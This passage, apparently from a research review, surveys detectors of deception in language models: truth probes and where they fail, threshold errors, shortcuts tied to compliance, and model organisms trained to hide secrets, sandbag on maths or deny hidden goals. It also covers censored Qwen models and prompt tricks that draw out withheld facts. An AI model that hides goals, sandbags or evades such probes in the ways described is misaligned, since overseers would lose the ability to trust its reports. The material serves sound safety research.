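Marks and Tegmark returned to plain statements and studied the LLaMA-2 models. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "x is larger than y" and in the opposite direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. They concluded that larger models represent truth in a more general way. A probe trained on statements with and without negation about one topic also worked on other topics, but a probe trained only on statements without negation failed on negated ones.

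Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions. They approximate a statement's vector as

**a** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τp**t**_P

where **μ** is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction **t**_G points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, **t**_P, reverses when the statement contains "not". Among plain statements, true and false therefore differ by twice **t**_G + **t**_P, and a probe trained only on them learns roughly that sum. Among negated statements they differ by twice **t**_G − **t**_P. Multiplying the sum by the difference gives |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|², which is close to zero when the two directions have similar lengths, so the probe can hardly separate negated statements at all.

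The direction **t**_G alone separated true from false statements, with plain and negated statements pooled, at an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3 8B. It also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-direction structure in Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and two Gemma models. Their probe was 94% accurate at detecting lies that the model itself had generated. Li and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues all used Llama and none used Qwen, so the models studied in this period were also mostly Llama.

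Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on over 40 datasets to try to make it more general. Their tests on other tasks and subjects supported the idea that one boundary can separate a model's correct and incorrect outputs in many settings.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason why such a boundary exists. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones, and likewise for false statements. The model first memorized individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, it may partly track what kind of text they are reading, and a probe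 could then follow the speaker's version of the facts.

### The Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B

A truth probe can miss a reply that misleads without stating anything false, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained their probe to recognize an intention to deceive. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and prefilled the same factual statement after both instructions. They left out the statement's last five tokens, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the" and the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement was true. The two classes differed only in the instruction. They fitted a logistic regression to the remaining tokens' activations at layer 22 and, at test time, averaged the token scores over a reply.

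The tests used replies the model wrote itself, in situations very different from stating simple facts. In one, the model acts as a stock trader and conceals that it traded on inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Others involve fictional scenarios and role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues report that AUROC exceeded 0.96 on such tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They report that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

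Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match its reported performance only by following the released code where it differed from the paper. The paper describes averaging the scores within each Alpaca answer and setting the threshold so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing test dropped from 96% to 73.2%.

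A drop in the catch rate means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Differences in answer length could cause this. Suppose 97 answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, and three answers have ten tokens each and high scores. The three short answers supply only 30 of 19,430 tokens, about 0.15%, so they barely affect the pooled threshold. If all three exceed it, the false positive rate is 3%.

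The correction changes the threshold but not how the probe ranks replies. Cooney and colleagues give the corrected figure only for the role-playing test, so it shouldn't replace the reported figures for insider trading or underperformance. Their results on a wider set of prompted lies are broadly consistent with the corrected figure. On that set, the same recipe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 with Llama 3.3 70B, which would mean catching about 69% of lies if it wrongly flagged exactly 1% of honest answers.

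### How many alarms are correct

Suppose one message in 100 is a lie and a probe has a 1% false positive rate. Among 10,000 messages, 100 are lies and 9,900 are honest, so the probe raises 99 false alarms. If it catches 96% of the lies, 96 of its 195 alarms, or 49%, are correct. If it catches 73.2% of them, about 43% of its alarms are correct.

More generally, if π is the share of messages that are lies, t the catch rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). When lies are rare, f affects this share much more than t does. The correction to the Goldowsky-Dill probe reduces the number of lies caught by almost a quarter, but lowers the share of correct alarms by only about six percentage points. If the false positive rate were 5%, only 16% of alarms would be correct at the higher catch rate and 13% at the lower one. The 49% figure overstates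 the share of correct alarms at the original threshold, because that threshold flagged more than 1% of honest answers.

A 1% rate measured on Alpaca may not hold elsewhere, because honest replies in other settings can score differently on the probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because a spokesperson in that position would be expected to deny knowing.

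Anyone running a probe on a creative-writing service should therefore set the threshold on honest text from that service. The sample needs to be fairly large, because with 200 honest replies, the two highest scores alone determine a 1% threshold, and one unusual reply could move it a long way. Small technical choices also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that changing the layer the probe reads could greatly change the share of lies it catches.

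### What probes track instead of truth

In training text, truth usually correlates with other properties, such as likelihood, and a probe can score well by detecting any of them. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of plain statements about cities and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since the model still gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is not in". They included negated statements, and text with likely and unlikely endings but no factual content, partly to check that their probes weren't just measuring likelihood.

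Von Klinski and colleagues ran a similar check for lie probes. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 15 characters to play, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would disagree with the facts. A human reviewer checked all 8,916 replies.

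They then tested eight earlier probes, all linear. These included the truth probe of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, Zou and colleagues' honesty probe, and three probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?". Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained theirs on nearly 130,000 replies, in pairs of one truthful and one dishonest reply to the same prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on just one pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?".

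The table lists the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B, with probes labeled by the contrast in their training data. The chat version of the truth probe has its own row.

| Training contrast | Replies under their own prompts | Both replies under the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Character's belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statement, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
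| True or false statement, in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answer to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
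| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most probes scored well in the first column, but a probe could get a perfect score there just by recognizing the system prompt, the instructions that open the conversation. Every true reply followed the assistant's prompt, and every false one followed a character's. For the next column, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false replies after the character's prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, dropped from 0.86 to 0.44. Cooney and colleagues' probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33, so it tended to rank lies as more honest than truthful replies.

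Prefilling can't explain most of these drops, even though the model didn't write the truthful reply while playing the character and the text may have been unfamiliar to it. When von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the assistant's prompt instead, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored 0.99 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.82. Under a character's prompt, the true reply is less likely than the false one and disobeys the instruction, so a probe that relies on either property will rank the two replies in the wrong order.

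The last three columns test these properties separately. In the likelihood test, many earlier rounds award points for wrong answers, so the model comes to predict another wrong answer. In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt lets it give a different answer. In the compliance test, the prompt specifies a number in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

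Compliance caused the most trouble. All but one of the earlier probes scored well below 0.5, meaning they mostly ranked the wrong answer that followed instructions as the more truthful one. The exception scored 0.96 but had ranked answers in the wrong order in other tests. This is a serious problem for auditing because a model that lies on instruction is also complying.

The role-play results are easier to dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. Under Cooney and colleagues' narrower definition, some of these replies may be sincere, and a probe that doesn't flag them might be working correctly. Someone who wants to protect users from false claims can reasonably want a probe to flag such replies even if they are sincere, but evidence of deliberate deception requires the narrower definition. The bracket test doesn't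 depend on this choice, since correct punctuation doesn't make a wrong sum sincere.

### Changing the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues address this by adding training examples in which truth conflicts with obedience and likelihood. They started with true and false statements in chat format, with and without "not". They then added questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to answer "No" whatever the question. They included both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labeled "Yes" as honest. The probe can't rely on obedience in these examples because the obedient answer is always false. It can't rely on likelihood either, because the model assigned the obedient answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two replies.

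The resulting probe scored at least 0.90 in both role-play conditions on all three models, which none of the earlier probes did. Its near-perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are less impressive, because it was trained on data in which neither likelihood nor compliance predicted the label. The role-play scores are better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

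The choice of token also made a large difference. Moving the plain-text truth probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the turn raised its role-play score from 0.63 to 0.90. Adding the questions with a forced wrong answer to the training data raised it to 0.98. A comparison of new and old probes should therefore use the same token for both, so that the effect of the token isn't mistaken for an effect of the training data.

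Some shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe was almost perfect on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests but scored 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt, so something else must have caused its errors. The new probe's weakest result for a single character was 0.69, for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be mixed up inside the model with facts about the real world. Their tests used single questions and prompted characters. Because they reported AUROC, their results don't show how many false alarms the probe would raise at a practical threshold.

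Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of instructions, and varied the instructions, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens to see how each affected performance. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

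These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, but the Gemma experiment covered only three layers, 20, 25 and 31. The results therefore don't show that probes work at every layer, and the two probes that failed at layers 4 and 5 of Llama suggest that some layers don't work.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that these probes detect deceptive intent, because changing the instruction mattered much more than changing the facts. The probes may instead detect which instruction the model received, since that is what their training labels record. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's poor result when both replies shared a prompt fits this explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a prefilled reply is weak evidence of what the model itself intended.

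Their remedy is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception that an organization worries about. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. A probe trained with the standard Goldowsky-Dill instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across the ten test sets, and the best single replacement pair raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. The largest gain was on MASK benchmark questions about known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still poor.

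Two further tests better show what a user could achieve. Natarajan and colleagues generated new test sets for the 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for each kind beat the ordinary probe on 12 of them. The matching probe was among the three best specialized probes on only eight. They also chose the best specialized probe on half of each original test set and tried it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching the probe to the deception seems to help, but choosing a probe by the name of the deception doesn't reliably find the best one. A user needs some labeled examples of the lies in question to choose it.

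Training on more varied instructions doesn't always produce a better general probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Natarajan and colleagues' wider range of contrasts, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. For a new study, von Klinski and colleagues' approach is easier to start with, because it needs only simple facts and the researcher doesn't have to know in advance how the model will deceive. However, they did not test it on models fine-tuned to lie.

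## Showing that the model knows the truth it withholds

A lie detector's score depends on the labels in its test data, and a false answer isn't always a lie. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still treats the sky as blue, but it is sincerely wrong if it has come to believe that the sky is green. It may also have learned to write "green" after any question about the sky, with no belief involved. A detector that classifies the claim as honest is wrong only in the first case.

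Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use animal behaviour to distinguish automatic from deliberate deception. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. This is more likely if it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would stop if she expected something else. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want detectors for deliberate deception like the poker player's. The definition of a lie that Cooney and colleagues use requires less, but it still excludes automatic responses.

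### Four ways to establish a belief

The easiest way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask it a neutral question first. Cooney and colleagues did this in a trivia test with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. The method assumes that the model still knows the answer when a later prompt tells it to mislead.

The assumption can fail because a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini say it was anything else without strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The effect disappeared when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, so obedience alone doesn't seem to explain it. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, even though Gemini would have answered "Gemini" to a neutral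 question in another conversation.

A neutral question also needs a correct answer key, because if the key is wrong, an answer labeled a lie may be the better one. One part of *Liars' Bench* uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers correctly under harmless phrasings and wrongly when the right answer would do harm, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP with a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It flagged the listed answer as wrong for 20% of the questions and marked another 10% as having several defensible answers or none. In the Llama 3.3 70B transcripts, its judgments conflicted with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model makes mistakes too, but Cooney and colleagues found a similar error rate in WMDP when they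 spot-checked it by hand.

Asking a question in several wordings and settings guards against lucky guesses and odd phrasings. It works less well on a model that is keeping up a lie, because the model will repeat the lie each time. The researcher then has to get the truth in some other setting and argue that the model holds the same belief in the original one. Researchers often do this by prefilling the start of the reply. Cooney and colleagues consider an opening such as "The answer is" fairly safe, but an opening that contains part of the answer could create the belief it was meant to reveal.

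Behaviour that depends on the hidden fact is stronger evidence than another statement about it. We infer what animals believe from what they do, and this works because we can usually guess what they want. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. A chat model also does nothing except write, so a researcher can catch it contradicting itself but can't easily tell which statement reflects its belief. Tasks that require the hidden fact avoid some of these problems, as when a French translation revealed what Cooney and colleagues' gender model knew. Researchers can set more such tasks for models that run code or use tools.

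A model can state its belief outright in its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, which seem to need it to carry out complicated deception. But the reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer. Labels based on it also mark a lie as honest if the model didn't write about lying, so a detector could score well just by recognizing text about deceiving people. If future models learn to deceive without writing about it, such a test set wouldn't show that the detector misses their lies.

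### The circularity

All four methods are themselves ways to detect lies, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says catches it lying, at least in one setting. Cooney and colleagues point out that test sets can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed. If a team trains 100 models to keep secrets and can confirm the hidden belief in 40 of them, a detector's score on those 40 doesn't show how well it would do on the other 60, some of which may be better liars. Cooney and colleagues also suspect that a belief that shows up under several methods may be easier to detect by any further method, though nobody has measured how much easier.

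A partial solution is to verify the model's belief using evidence the detector doesn't see. If the model's reasoning reveals the belief but its final answer does not, the researcher can use the reasoning to label the examples and give the detector only the answer. This is a fair test for a probe that ignores the reasoning, but not for a detector that reads it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by asking the model what it knows, if training it to be honest where humans can check its answers were sure to make it honest elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on the model's behaviour can guarantee this, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The model might instead learn to give the answers that humans would judge to be true, which earn the same feedback. The theorem doesn't show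 that such training usually fails.

### Building a model with a secret

Model organisms make it easier to know what a model is hiding, because the researcher chooses the secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set out to make a model that would treat every user as female while denying that it knew the user's gender. They also made a version that treats every user as male, and built both from the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

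Cywiński and colleagues first generated 500 examples of users asking about themselves, with answers that suit only one gender. When a user asks how much iron someone like them needs, for instance, the example answer for the female-user model gives 18 mg a day and mentions menstruation, while the one for the male-user model gives 8 mg. No example states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it from the pattern. Another 150 examples trained it to refuse when a user asks, "What is my gender?" Early versions often confused the user's gender with the model's own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which the model explains that an AI has no gender.

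They then mixed in ten times as many unrelated chats as examples introducing the secret. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its topic in a model's activations, and those traces make the secret unrealistically easy to find. An earlier draft of the study left out the unrelated chats, and methods that read activations did far too well on one of its other models. The fine-tuning took only two passes through the data on a single graphics card, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

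To check that the model had learned the secret and hadn't just learned to refuse, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 400 questions with two possible answers, one correct for women and one for men. The original Gemma scored near chance. The trained model did about as well as an ordinary Gemma whose prompt stated the user's gender.

They built two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One, also based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The other, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows instructions encoded in Base64 but refuses to reveal them.

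### Getting the secret out

The next experiment measured how well various methods reveal these secrets. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, received a direct request for the secret, the secret-keeper's reply, and the output of one method, then guessed the secret. The table gives the average scores. For gender and the secret word, these are percentages of correct guesses, and for the encoded instruction, they are ratings of the best of five guesses on a scale from 0 to 100.

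| What the auditor saw besides the reply | Gender (Gemma) | Encoded instruction (Llama) | Secret word (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| Words the model would predict from a middle layer | 66 | 21 | 4 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 58 | 52 | 3 |
| Descriptions of active features | 87 | 26 | 1 |
| A reply whose opening the researchers wrote | 95 | 96 | 4 |
| The model's continuation of the user's message | 98 | 97 | 7 |

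The "features" come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that people can often interpret. The two methods at the bottom use the model's text instead of its activations. In one, the researchers begin the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue. In the other, they have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to withhold the secret seems to apply less. Both methods require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which anyone running downloaded weights has.

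For gender, the signal in the activations came from the fine-tuning. On a set of everyday questions, feature descriptions from the fine-tuned model raised the auditor's accuracy from 52% to 85%. With the same tool applied to the original Gemma, accuracy was 50%.

The secret-word experiment shows a limit of reading activations. When a user asked for a hint, the most useful activation method raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85%. When the user demanded the word itself, no method got past 7%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a demand without representing the word internally, so the activations often contain no trace of it. Similarly, a probe that reads activations during any denial may miss the truth even though the model would use it a moment later. A researcher looking for a withheld fact should therefore also record activations while the model does a task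 that requires that fact.

These secrets are easy to uncover for other reasons too. Gender has only two values here, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person could probably work out the secrets through a longer conversation. Each secret also came from a single round of fine-tuning, whereas one that developed over a full training process might be spread more widely through the network.

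### Doubts about the existing organisms

Cooney and colleagues also asked what evidence the makers of the seven open-weight families in their catalogue gave that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of three families (the password-locked models, the sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues, and *AuditBench*) had checked only that the behaviour appeared. Taylor and colleagues wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

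There is some evidence of knowledge in three more families of models, but a learned reflex could also explain it. The secret word never appeared in its model's training data, and the model with encoded instructions was tested on instructions that weren't in its training data either. Cywiński and colleagues take this as a sign of real knowledge, but Cooney and colleagues say it's hard to rule out that the models learned a pattern linking inputs to outputs. They have the same doubt about a model from *Liars' Bench* that underperforms when a prompt contains one of a set of related trigger phrases.

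The secret-gender models did best, because their makers had tested them on new questions that depended on gender without mentioning it. Cooney and colleagues then gave them harder tests, and the original female version assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A male version from *Liars' Bench* assumed the right gender 49% of the time.

The older model organisms may still have been lying. Most of their makers wanted to test whether auditors could find a hidden behaviour, which doesn't depend on whether a belief underlies it. But this matters when someone reuses the models to evaluate a lie detector, because if the detector flags no lie, the researcher can't tell whether it missed one or there was none.

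Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B often confesses to hidden goals that it doesn't have, and fine-tuning a real hidden goal into it doesn't make its answers much clearer. Cooney and colleagues questioned a copy that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train AI systems. It confessed on three of the 11 questions where a confession was the true answer, but on two of those three, the ordinary Llama had falsely given the same answer. The fine-tuned model agreed that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective", and it falsely confessed to wanting to take over the world. The answers alone don't show whether its eight denials were lies or whether it has little insight into its own training.

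### Thirteen organisms on Qwen

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained their own organisms on two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They used seven hidden behaviours. Four came from *AuditBench*: avoiding requests that could increase animal suffering, praising the work of anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly promoting itself over other models. Two were the female and male gender secrets. The last was deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. This gave 13 usable organisms rather than 14, because the model trained on one combination didn't lie consistently enough.

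Cooney and colleagues described each behaviour in a system prompt, which told the model to reason openly about the secret but deny it in its answer. Claude wrote about 2,000 questions per behaviour, the ordinary Qwen answered them under that prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the questions, reasoning and answers, so that it would behave this way without instructions.

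For the detector tests, Cooney and colleagues asked each organism directly about its secret and about things it had no reason to hide. The gender models, for example, had to say whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. The researchers discarded every reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

The training data included the reasoning, so the reasoning could be a learned script. To test this, the researchers gave the gender and maths models new tasks in which the secret mattered but nobody asked about it, such as the French translation or a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The gender models assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The researchers didn't expect a perfect score, because a good answer didn't always need the gender. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions.

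This is better evidence than there was for the older model organisms, though it still relies partly on the reasoning. The gender figures include assumptions that appear in either the answer or the reasoning. The older models could show them only in the answer, so the comparison favours the new ones. Cooney and colleagues don't report such tests for the four *AuditBench* behaviours.

On these organisms, every detector that didn't read the reasoning lost much of its accuracy:

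| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the figures are medians. Cooney and colleagues say they measured the drop on the same models, but their separate results for the two ordinary Qwen models don't match the medians for prompted lies. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on those two models, and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.76 and 0.80. The probe's real drop may therefore be larger than the table suggests and the other detector's smaller, but both are substantial either way.

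The fourth detector, the language-model judge that read the whole transcript, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It also did worse here than on prompted lies from the ordinary Qwen models, where it scored 0.97 and 0.95. It beat the other detectors partly because the test set included only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge could read that reasoning.

The drop also doesn't come entirely from fine-tuning. The prompted lies were mostly false answers to trivia questions, while the trained ones were denials about the model itself, so the type of lie changed along with the training. Cooney and colleagues separated these two factors for the gender secret by giving an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt without fine-tuning it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector 0.51, so both already failed on this kind of lie when it was prompted.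 The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The control covers only one secret on one model, so the cause of the drop is less certain for the other behaviours.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors like these can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal". A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 could still help an auditor decide which conversations to look at more closely.

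### Censored Qwen models

Researchers can also get trustworthy labels from models that already withhold information. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies two such models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 VL 8B. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen3 usually refuses, deflects or says something false, but occasionally answers accurately. The accurate answers suggest that the model has learned at least some of the facts, which researchers did not have to plant.

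The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, capping the number from each topic. They tuned their methods on ten questions and tested them on the other 90. To get an answer key, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. This produced over 1,500 facts.

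They then tried to get the models to disclose more without using any material on the censored topics. Three methods worked best. The first dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document contrasting a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". The second put 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one. The third fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty. Over ten attempts per question, the ordinary Qwen3 VL 8B's answers included 26% of the facts, and the fine-tuned version's included 73%. Since the fine-tuning data contained nothing about these topics, the extra facts must already have been in the model.

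Some of these methods probably work by weakening the censorship rather than by making the model more honest, since filling the conversation with random chat and fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions also helped. Fine-tuning on the same Alpaca questions with answers written by DeepSeek lowered honesty. The document format and the 16 examples also worked on three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty beforehand. No method removed all the false answers.

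Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was the best method on Cywiński and colleagues' gender model, but it made both Qwen models less honest than they were by default. Qwen3 32B usually wrote another censored answer, and Qwen3 VL 8B tended to stop after a few words. A method that works on a model organism can therefore fail on a model that its developer trained to withhold facts.

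Detecting false answers was fairly easy. The researchers showed each censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This self-check did almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored and supplied the answer key. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked on Qwen3 32B, but with more false alarms. It failed on Qwen3 VL 8B, which called its answers inaccurate more often when they were true than when they were false. A probe trained on unrelated facts nearly matched the self-check on Qwen3 VL 8B but did worse on Qwen3 32B. The researchers had chosen the probe's instructions and layer partly by how well it did on the ten tuning questions, so it wasn't developed completely without data on the topic.

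The labels record whether an answer was accurate and complete, not whether the model believed it to be false. The researchers excluded answers on which their measures of accuracy disagreed, which makes the task easier. They also showed that the model knew the facts overall, but not that it knew the facts relevant to each answer. Even the best version of Qwen3 VL 8B left out more than a quarter of the facts. It may not know some of them, so some of its false answers may be mistakes rather than lies.

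### How far censorship resembles other lying

Political censorship has some advantages over a model organism as a test case. The knowledge comes from ordinary training, the censorship comes from a developer's full training process, and the false answers reach real users. Such censorship closely matches cases where a company trains a model to withhold something it knows.

Censorship is a weaker match for a model that hides a goal of its own. The censored topics are well known and the answers are public, so anybody with an uncensored model can check them, but there is no such reference answer for a model's denial that it is sandbagging. EleutherAI, a research group, noticed the same limitation in a lie-detection contest, where many lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. Censorship may also be closer to a reflex than to a strategy. A mention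 of Tiananmen could trigger a trained response without the model considering what the user will believe. A few random chats weaken the response, which fits that explanation. A clever strategy should be harder to disrupt, though nobody has shown that it would be.

The results on Qwen3 don't offset the poor results on trained organisms, because the detectors had different tasks. They had to recognize false statements about history and politics in the censored models, but false statements about the model itself in the organisms. A model may represent the truth about public events more clearly than the truth about its own habits.

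### Role-play and the dispute over what counts

Many lie-detection tests ask the model to play a role, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such tests show deception. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and clipped voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, even though writing a character who lies isn't an attempt to deceive the reader.

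Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so this doesn't prove that it had doubts while it was playing the agent. The same worry applies to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading test.

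Sometimes a model obeys an instruction and tells the user what it is doing. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, the prompt allowed only a single letter as an answer and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. The benchmark now uses different prompts.

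Smith and colleagues also considered the simpler task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They agree that examples would be easier to produce, but think it would still be hard to establish what the model believes. Two replies to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* on the forum LessWrong address this problem in different ways. One is by a researcher who has worked on evaluating lie detectors. He or she recommends the paper and says that progress has been slow for the reasons it gives, but argues that researchers can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. This approach suits the trivia questions and the censored facts well, but is much less suited to statements about a model's own goals, which an auditor would most like to check.

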